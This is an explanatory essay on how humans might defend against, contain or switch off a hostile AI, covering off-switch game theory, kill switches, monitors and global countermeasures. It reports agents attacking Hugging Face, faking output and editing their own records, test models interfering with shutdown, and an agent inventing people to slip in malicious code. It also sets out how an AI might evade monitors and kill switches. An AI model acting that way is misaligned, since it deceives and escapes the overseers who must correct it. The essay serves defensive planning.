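He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission of an airborne disease to a quarter. Telling people as soon as they are infected, so that they stay away from others, might cut the remainder to a third, and stronger immune systems might divide it by another 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings that down to 0.83, and an outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case.

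The factors are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. With factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.2, transmission would fall only 3.6-fold. That would stop a flu that each infected person passes to two others, but each measles case would still cause about four more. An AI could also choose a disease that the defences handled badly. Buterin therefore wants sensors that continuously read the genetic material in the air and could detect an unknown virus before anyone felt ill.

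He argues that a good chance of even partial failure might deter an already powerful AI from such an attack, though he doesn't claim that humans would come through one unharmed. Suppose the AI had 90% of what it wanted, would get the rest if an attack succeeded, and would lose everything if it failed. It should then attack only if it was more than 90% sure of success. The deterrent would be much weaker if the AI expected humans to shut it down anyway, because it would have little to lose by attacking.

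Buterin is similarly optimistic about cyberattacks. He argues that an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finding program would find many ways in, but if everyone had one, developers could find the bugs before releasing their software. He adds that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than its believers imagine. This is a good argument about new software, but power stations and waterworks often run old equipment for decades, and somebody has to replace it.

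His argument also requires that local authorities run their own physical security, and that the AI can't hack all of them at once or persuade people they don't need defences. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have their own AI, running on their own devices and loyal only to them. He thinks it might be enough at first to protect politicians, officials and others who make the most important decisions.

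### Who would build them?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts much of this. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular form of attack, and suspects that a real war would be messier than the one in his scenario. But in that scenario, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the most advanced AI systems are all misaligned. Those systems would design the filters, sensors and vaccines, and could do excellent work on every defence except those that would stop them.

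Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, replied to Kokotajlo that humans might catch an AI holding back good ideas for defense. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubts that suspicion would be enough. Many people already think AI companies neglect obvious reforms, he says, but they can't agree on whether this shows bad intent or an honest difference of opinion. He thinks the staff of a company with a misaligned AI would disagree about the AI in the same way, and that the company's leaders would probably trust it.

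The two also disagree about how far behind a friendly AI could be and still protect people. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would let the hostile AI win. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thinks six months matters less, because a takeover would require physical construction that takes years.

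Davidson's point is strongest for an AI that still needs to build factories and robots. If companies and armies had already built them and put the AI in charge before the conflict began, anyone who wanted defences would have needed to start long before they had proof of a threat. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky doubts that people would start that early. He asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began to encourage them.

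### Hardening infrastructure against a superintelligence

RAND researchers have since argued that people could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Their paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, relies largely on methods that already protect secrets from humans. Operators can keep important computers off every network, surround them with metal that blocks radio signals, limit how much data can pass in or out, and encrypt what they send. They can also require several people to agree before anyone opens a protected system.

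Encryption can set limits that intelligence can't easily overcome. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An AI that tried 10²¹ of them every second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. Unless the mathematics or the software had a flaw, even a superintelligence would do better to steal the key than to guess it.

Stealing control of infrastructure might not be very hard. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control computers weren't connected to the internet. Somebody probably carried it inside on a USB stick. Humans managed that, so a superintelligence presumably could too. Requiring several people to approve an action helps only if the AI can't deceive them all with the same story. Safeguards would also have to cover a huge number of pumps, substations and chemical plants, which could take many years.

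Recovering from an attack may be easier than preventing every one. In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours by closing the switches by hand. The hackers couldn't stop this through the computers because the switches still worked without the computers.

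Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators preserve such fallbacks, even though they cost money and are less efficient. He also suggests limits on what AI agents can do and how fast, and ways to disconnect a system from its neighbours in an emergency. He has accidents in mind more than war. A hostile AI might get around the limits on agents, but it would have trouble stopping a trained engineer from using a mechanical switch.

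Competition makes these fallbacks hard to keep. A company that pays for spare staff and manual equipment has higher costs than one that doesn't. It may also get little protection, because a careless supplier or customer can still expose it to trouble. Jackson compares this with the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when researchers worried that companies would not invest in security because others might not. They proposed that companies cooperate. Governments could also require fallbacks by law.

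### The rising cost of switching AI off

Humans and AI use much of the same infrastructure, so either side could hurt itself by attacking it. An AI that needed human workers and public electricity would gain little from a long blackout. It might threaten one instead, and the threat would be more believable if the AI had its own power supply.

People may also die if humans switch off an AI that runs hospitals, water works or food deliveries, even if the AI doesn't resist. Epidemiologists G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 deaths in New York, a city of eight million. Most of the city had power again within about a day, and its hospitals, shops and emergency services still had people who knew how to work without computers. A longer failure in a city without such people could be far worse.

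The harm from switching off an AI depends less on how much work it does than on how much of that work people could take back. Suppose an AI dispatches ambulances for 1,000 emergencies a day in a large city. At first, the city keeps enough dispatchers to handle 900 of them without it, so if officials switch off the AI, 100 emergencies a day go unanswered. Ten years later, the AI is doing the same job, but the city has kept only enough dispatchers to handle 100 emergencies a day. Switching off the AI would then leave 900 a day unanswered.

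This would also change how much evidence people needed before acting. Suppose that leaving a misaligned AI running would kill ten million people, while switching it off would kill 50,000. Officials who wanted only to minimise deaths should switch it off if they thought there was more than a 0.5% chance that it was misaligned. If switching it off would kill a million people, they should wait until the chance was above 10%. Real officials would probably wait longer, because everyone would see the deaths they had caused without knowing how many they had prevented.

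More selective controls would reduce the harm from shutting AI down. Jackson points out that many companies may run their AI in the same data centre, where operators have trouble telling which system is causing harm. If they can't tell, they may have to turn off or disconnect the whole building, including services that people need. He wants data centres to be able to find and stop one system while the others keep running. That would work best against a single rogue AI, but would help much less if that AI was also running the hospitals.

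An AI could benefit from this dependence without attacking anyone. In the first example of Goldstein's bargaining model, humans would give up as much as 0.6 of the prize to avoid a war. If greater dependence raised their wartime losses from 0.2 to 0.5, they would give up as much as 0.9, even though the AI would be no more likely to win.

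## Would the fail-safes work?

Even if officials decided to switch off an AI despite the harm to people who relied on it, they would need a switch that worked. Engineers have built fail-safes into machines for more than a century. On a train with air brakes, air pressure keeps the brakes off, so the train stops if a hose bursts. A kill switch is also a fail-safe, but a person has to operate it.

Unlike a train, an AI with a goal might have a reason to defeat its fail-safes, because it usually can't reach the goal once someone has switched it off. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off.

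Fail-safes for AI can sit in five places, and each makes a different assumption about the AI.

| Where it sits | Example | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's training | An AI that lets people switch it off because it wants what they want | Training has given the AI the aims its developers intended |
| The software around it | Isolated test computers, or a monitor that pauses a suspicious agent | The AI can't break through the software or hide what it is doing |
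| Chips and power supply | A switch that cuts the electricity | The AI runs only on equipment that has the switch |
| Weapons | A drone that breaks off its attack after a set time | The AI hasn't changed the weapon's software |
| Human operators | An officer who doubts a warning | The AI can't deceive the officer or act before the officer decides |

Only the training-based fail-safes depend on the AI having good intentions. People could use the others against a hostile AI of roughly human ability, but a superintelligence would be more likely to find a way around them.

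### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI would choose to leave its own off switch alone. In the model, the AI is considering an action on behalf of one person. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it act or switch it off. The AI wants whatever is best for her but isn't sure what that is.

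Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to its human overseer and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI waits for her decision, she will allow the action when it is good for her and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6. The AI therefore does best to leave its off switch working, because it learns from her decision whether the action is good for her.

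This safeguard works only if the AI shares its operator's aims. An AI that gained 10 points from the action, whatever the effect on her, would expect only 6 from waiting for her decision, since she would stop it 40% of the time. It would therefore disable the switch, even if it were unsure what she wanted, because its gain wouldn't depend on her wishes.

The AI must also be unsure how much the action is worth to the human. If it were certain that the action was worth +10 to her, acting and waiting for her decision would both be worth 10, so it would gain nothing by asking.

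Finally, the AI has to trust her judgement. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1, which is worse than switching off. The table shows how often she could be wrong before the AI would do better without her, if she is equally likely to misjudge a good action and a bad one.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Best result without her | Result if she never errs | Error rate at which the AI stops waiting |
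| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0 (switches off) | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 (acts) | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 (acts) | 9.9 | 2% |

The surer the AI is, the fewer human mistakes it will tolerate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a different kind of error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the AI might hold and any pattern of human error.

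Sometimes the AI would be right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might consider adults similarly unfit to have one.

### When the AI knows more than people do

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even an AI that wants exactly what a rational human wants may act without giving her the chance to switch it off.

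In their example, a woman asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a program that works on only one of them, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
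| Her computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she has to decide without knowing which program it has. On the old system she expects −1, so she refuses. On the new one she expects +2, so she agrees. The average payoff over the two systems is 1.

They do better if the AI runs the old-system program without asking and asks only about the new-system program. The old-system program is worth (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on average. When the AI asks about the new-system program, she can refuse if she has the old system and gain 5 if she has the new one, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75, although the AI now bypasses her half the time.

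If the AI could tell the human everything it knew, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, sometimes makes the AI defer less. An AI that knows everything the human knows has no reason to defer at all. A superintelligence that understood people perfectly might also have no reason to defer, and people would have trouble telling it apart from one that ignored them for its own ends.

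Asking must also have no downside. An AI that is 95% confident gains only 1 by waiting, so it should act at once if it would lose more than that from the delay. Delays do serious harm in combat, where armies are under the most pressure to give machines control.

The game describes an AI that developers would like to build, but they don't yet have a reliable way to give a model this combination of aims and doubts. A misaligned AI lacks the right aims by definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites tests in which AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down.

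### What happened at Hugging Face

If training doesn't produce an AI that accepts shutdown, the software around it has to contain it. OpenAI was relying on software to isolate its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July joined the attack, according to an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

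Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI model it used to sort through security alerts helped to reveal the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents' last recorded action came on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access. Staff then rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

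OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, it traced the attack to its agents. In the meantime, the agents had kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until the company began to stop the test runs on 19 July. It later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

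OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and going online without permission, more than seven weeks before the company understood what was happening. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher later found evidence that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May.

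Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack by cutting a connection. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but didn't realise it needed to. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's published account, mentions no resistance from the agents when staff began to stop the runs, so the incident provides little evidence about whether an AI could defeat a kill switch and more about how long people can take to use one.

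OpenAI ran these tests without some of its best safeguards. It had monitors that read an AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't use them. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this may be too optimistic because OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident. In a later test, the software and instructions that OpenAI normally uses in ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI had left such protections off to measure what the models could do.

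Monitors of this kind also depend on the AI's reasoning and records being honest. METR and Redwood Research found that agents had deliberately produced false output in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined. The examples were simple and easy to notice, and the false output seldom seemed intended to deceive humans. Agents also tried to edit the records of their own actions, but the investigators saw no sign that they had changed the original transcripts. An AI fighting humans would have a much stronger reason to tamper with its records.

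One fail-safe even hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run.

### Alarms and the people who answer them

OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes is quick for people, but 700 agents could do 350 agent-hours of work in that time. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious alarms to trigger a shutdown automatically.

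Stock exchanges automatically halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement passes a safe limit. Gruetzemacher recommends similar "circuit breakers" for AI, which should also disconnect a system if someone tampers with the breaker. He thinks they suit accidents in which machines interact too fast for people to follow. An AI trying to escape could adapt to them, so he recommends that people take deliberate steps against it and reverse none of them until they are sure the AI is contained. He also advises against using automatic breakers for most shutdowns of whole power systems, because a false alarm could be catastrophic.

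False alarms are hard to avoid when real emergencies are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 test runs is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of harmless runs. In a million runs, the monitor would raise 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Staff could dismiss every alarm and be right about 99% of the time, so they would soon get used to doing it.

Stanislav Petrov was right to dismiss a missile alarm in 1983, when Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. He later said he had been only about half sure the alarm was false. Ground radar showed nothing, but it would not have detected real missiles until some minutes later, so he had to decide before he could check. Petrov thought his civilian education had helped, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders.

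Petrov and OpenAI's on-call staff both doubted an alarm and let things continue as they were, so no warning of an attack went up Petrov's chain of command, and OpenAI's agents kept running. A human is a more reliable fail-safe when nothing dangerous happens if he hesitates. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step toward this, since staff who can't decide are supposed to pause the agents.

If an AI were trying to provoke a war and could predict how officers think, it would presumably show someone like Petrov hundreds of missiles instead of five. The officer would need a second source of information that the AI couldn't reach.

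### Weapons that stop themselves

Fail-safes in weapons are older than computers. A Hague Convention of 1907 banned anchored naval mines that stayed dangerous after breaking loose, and torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target.

The United States applies a similar idea to autonomous weapons in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. A weapon must be able to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version had the same rule but mentioned only the time limit.

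For example, an operator might send a drone to destroy a radar station in a particular valley within 30 minutes. If the drone hasn't found the station by then, it has to give up or ask what to do. If jamming prevents it from asking, it has to give up.

The U.S. Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons allows weapons that choose their own targets, and it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Other countries' forces don't have to follow the directive.

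Such limits work best when a weapon malfunctions or loses its target. An AI that took over the weapon might delete the limits or feed the weapon a false position inside its permitted area. The directive calls for protection against tampering, but nobody has tested that protection against a hostile AI in a war. Short battery life may be the most dependable fail-safe in Ukraine's ground robots, though an unintended one. Most of their batteries die within about a day.

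### Switches in robots and power stations

Gruetzemacher wants to build limits of this kind into machines on purpose. He argues that people don't need to outwit a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't change.

Under one proposal, an autonomous robot would need regular permission from a computer under human control. The robot's hardware would check a cryptographic signature on each permission, and no change to its software could override the check. If people stopped sending permissions, the robot would shut down without anyone having to find it.

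How well this worked would depend on how long each permission lasted. If it lasted 24 hours, hijacked robots could fight for up to a day after people stopped renewing it. One-hour permissions would stop them sooner, but a robot would also stop whenever it lost contact for an hour. Armies would particularly dislike this, because an enemy could disable their robots by jamming the signal.

Many American nuclear warheads already have a similar fail-safe, an electronic lock called a permissive action link that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. But people who want a weapon to be ready at all times have a reason to weaken its locks. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, said the Air Force for years used eight zeros as a code meant to prevent unauthorised launches. The Air Force has denied this.

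Gruetzemacher's other proposal is that every large power station and grid keep an emergency shutdown that people could operate by hand and that no hacker could bypass. To restart the system, two people would have to prove their identity with physical credentials. An AI trying to restore power would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading the people who held the credentials.

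He acknowledges that his examples are limited and that it is unclear which organisation could manage such an ambitious project. The rule might also miss small sites. The 160,000 copies in the smaller version of Karnofsky's scenario could run on an ordinary solar farm, whose owner might be working for the AI.

### Nvidia's objection

Some American policymakers and researchers want the chips themselves to include controls for disabling them remotely. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, rejected the idea in an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent weakness that its owner couldn't control and that hackers or hostile states could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but gave the authorities a way to listen in, and researchers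 soon found flaws in it.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected back doors in chips it wanted to sell in China. But the objection is serious, especially in a war against machines. A hostile AI that learned to operate the switch could turn off the chips its opponents used for defence, and its own chips would keep running if it had found a way to disable the switch on them.

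Armed forces have faced the same problem with missiles. The United States can destroy a test missile in flight by sending it a command, but it can't do this with the nuclear missiles it keeps ready for war, partly because of fears that an enemy might learn to send the command too.

Reber's argument is weaker against a switch that somebody has to operate in person, because an AI can't reach it through a network. But a government would then need at least one reliable person at each of AWS's 117 or more zones to shut them all down, and an AI that noticed the first few shutting down might move its work to the others. A remote switch could stop them all within seconds if nobody had sabotaged it. Designers could install both kinds, but then they would also have to defend the remote one.

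## Could humans defeat an AI that had already spread?

A kill switch is useful only if people know which computers to turn off. They would know this if the AI were still in its developer's data centres. But an AI that had copied itself around the world might be running on thousands of computers whose owners hadn't noticed it. People would then have to find every copy, or do something drastic enough to stop the copies they hadn't found.

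### How far could an AI spread?

In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how an AI might begin to spread. An AI agent could arrange to run on a cloud company's computers instead of its developer's. The developer couldn't turn it off there, and whoever was paying for the computers might not know about it. The agent could then get money or break into more machines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

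Anthropic ran a Google model with 26 billion weights on a network of 15 cheap Android TV boxes, and the model replicated across a simplified test network, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). Models of about this size could do many of the steps needed to spread without help, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably.

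Many computer scientists think a takeover of the internet is unlikely. John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that an AI would need many advanced chips, which are scarce, and human help to get them (*Could AI really take over the internet?*). Other critics say the models are too big to move easily.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of AI. A leading model needs racks of expensive chips, so it could hide only in data centres, where people could eventually find it and cut the power. A small model could hide in household devices, but it would be much less capable. Anthropic thinks the worst realistic case is a swarm of different models on different kinds of hardware.

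### The emergency Vermeer has in mind

Michael Vermeer, who worked on RAND's study of human extinction, told Vox that in discussions of how to fight an AI that has already spread, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" (*How to kill a rogue AI*). *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of these options.

He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that the authorities already know it threatens an imminent catastrophe. The AI may control important systems, act in the physical world and survive without human maintenance. No AI system of 2026 comes close to this. If an AI still needed people to repair its power supply, humans would have more ways to stop it and more time to try them.

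Vermeer considers only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. He therefore leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or disconnecting part of a network. He also leaves out missile strikes and microwave weapons, which would be hard to use on a global scale, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

### Nuclear explosions in space

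The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of radiation from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics and power grids below. At its strongest, the fastest part of the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. That is enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, and more across longer wires, perhaps destroying the small components connected to them.

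The United States saw some of these effects in July 1962, when it tested a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific. About 300 streetlights went out in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and the radiation later disabled several satellites. The test is weak evidence about modern chips, because the electronics of 1962 were very different.

To produce the strongest electromagnetic pulse, a nuclear warhead has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up. The pulse would reach more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would get more than 75% of the maximum strength. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it at that strength would take 15 million / 100,000 = 150 explosions. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100. Bigger bombs wouldn't help much, because above a certain size they hardly strengthen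 the pulse.

Humans would also have to space out the explosions, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the pulse. Nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be. An AI could use the gaps to switch off and unplug its spare equipment, since the damage depends partly on whether a device is running and what it is connected to.

Even a direct hit might leave the AI's chips working. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, which would reduce the 500 volts to 50. Many data centres are built roughly like this. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but it is still significant. Vermeer thinks setting off a pulse might be the only way to find out how much damage it would do.

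An electromagnetic pulse would probably damage the power grid more than computer chips, because power lines are long and exposed. An AI that relied on the public grid would lose its electricity, but so would hospitals and waterworks. Vermeer argues that an attack makes sense only if it weakens the AI's ability to threaten people more than their ability to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or stored backups, the pulse might destroy people's own computers and telephones just before they needed them most.

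Other nuclear powers might also retaliate. They would see American warheads exploding above their territory and their power grids failing, as they would expect at the start of a nuclear war. The United States could warn them first, but they might not believe the warning, and an AI that had broken into their communications could forge a different one.

Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for a successful high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack could be met. The attack is most practical against a short list of known targets, such as one country's data centres. But people who knew where the targets were would usually do better to cut off the targets' electricity.

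### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive and might keep an AI from copying itself to new computers or coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The first option is to attack routing. The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws these announcements, the rest of the internet can no longer reach it. Egypt's government did this to its own country in January 2011 by ordering the main internet providers to shut down, and most of the country was offline for five days.

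Egypt had to control only a few companies to shut down its internet. A worldwide shutdown would require nearly all the largest networks to withdraw their routes at about the same time, and most of those networks are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might automatically reverse it. Attackers could instead tamper with the certificates that some networks use to check routes, but too few networks rely on them for this to cause a worldwide shutdown. In a small survey in 2022, only 15% of participants had reviewed or tested an early version of the system.

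The second way is to attack the domain name system (DNS), which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would need to persuade only three friendly countries.

But each root server has copies around the world, nearly 2,000 in all, and other computers store the answers they have already received, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could save the numerical addresses in advance and carry on without names. People remember names better than numbers, so they would probably suffer more from this kind of shutdown than the AI would.

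The third way is to disconnect the internet's cables. More than 99% of internet traffic between continents travels through undersea cables, and networks exchange much of their traffic in buildings called internet exchange points. There are more than 1,000 of these exchanges and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect them all in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important groups of cables could stop most traffic, but satellites, smaller exchanges and private cables would still carry some.

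Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that there is "no central switch to flip", and that the variety of equipment on the internet makes it hard for an AI to take over everything. The same variety would make it hard for a government to shut the internet down.

Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI, and people would have to remove the copies without using the internet. If an AI had infected a million computers and people cleaned 99.9% of them, 1,000 would still be infected. If that number doubled every day after the internet reopened, the AI would be back on about a million computers in ten days. The shutdown would need to last until people had also repaired the weaknesses that let the AI spread.

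### Sending AI after AI

People might instead release programs that spread like the rogue AI and fight it on the computers it has taken over. Vermeer discusses two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto infected computers and use up the processing power on pointless calculations. They would have to keep changing so the AI couldn't delete them. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and remove the rogue AI's copies.

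One self-spreading program has already been used to remove another, though both were much simpler than an AI. In August 2003, after the Blaster worm had infected large numbers of Windows computers, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, that removed Blaster and installed the update that kept it out. Welchia produced so much traffic searching for new computers that it overloaded networks and disrupted Air Canada's check-in system. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

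A hunter/killer AI would be far more capable than Welchia and far more dangerous if it went wrong. It would need to break into computers, adapt to an intelligent enemy and act without waiting for permission, the same abilities that make a rogue AI dangerous. Vermeer suspects that people may not be able to control an AI strong enough to win. A kill switch would help, but the rogue AI might find it and use it to shut down the hunter/killer.

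The hunters would have an important advantage in computing power. Governments could give them whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to rely on stolen devices. If success depended mainly on computing power, a carefully restricted hunter might beat an unrestricted enemy. The hunters would lose this advantage if the AI had already taken over the largest data centres.

Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than the other two options, though highly speculative. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that most people who work in computer security think only AI can deal with the harmful use of models that anyone can download. No government could recall every copy of those models.

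### Using the options together

Vermeer suggests combining the options in layers. The AI tools would first remove as many copies of the AI as they could. An internet shutdown would then make it harder for the remaining copies to spread again. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would be a last resort, especially if the AI had robots or other machines in the physical world.

The order matters because the options interfere with one another. Hunters need a working network to reach infected computers, so shutting the network down too early would block them. A pulse strong enough to destroy the AI's chips could destroy the hunters' chips too.

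Combining several weak options may also help less than it appears to. If each of the three had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 49% (1 − 0.8³). But an AI that could beat the hunters would probably also be good at getting around a shutdown, so the real figure would be lower. Vermeer accepts that even the layered strategy might fail. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis but, above all, prevent one.

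His conclusion applies to the hardest case, and he deliberately left out the measures that would probably work best in easier ones. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers while testing AI agents. It ended the tests and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented people to support its attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, but the person running the project rejected the code.

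The institute knew which machines to isolate and had the authority to do it. A government facing a mysterious attack on a whole country would have neither advantage at first.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has studied how American officials might handle such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which the researchers, including Vermeer, ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

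Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who didn't need to prepare. They played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. All 11 players in the last run had worked in government, compared with only one of 12 in the third.

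In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what the president should do.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They haven't communicated with anyone, so their aims are unknown.

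Players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far.

### Working out who attacked

The first turn was difficult mainly because the right response depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading.

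The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess could start a war between two countries that needed to cooperate. Waiting would also be dangerous. If the number of computers the agents controlled doubled every day, it would grow 128-fold in the week between the two turns.

The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would give them more time, but they would still have to decide how to treat China.

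Real attacks have shown how hard it can be to identify who is responsible. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only a week after it ended, even though it had records of what they had done. An AI running on stolen computers might leave no such records, or false ones pointing to another country.

Knowing which AI model an attacker used doesn't necessarily reveal who the attacker is. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The same hacker asked an American AI tool, Claude Code, where to sell the data. Investigators who had identified only the models might have blamed a government, a company or a rogue AI for the work of one criminal.

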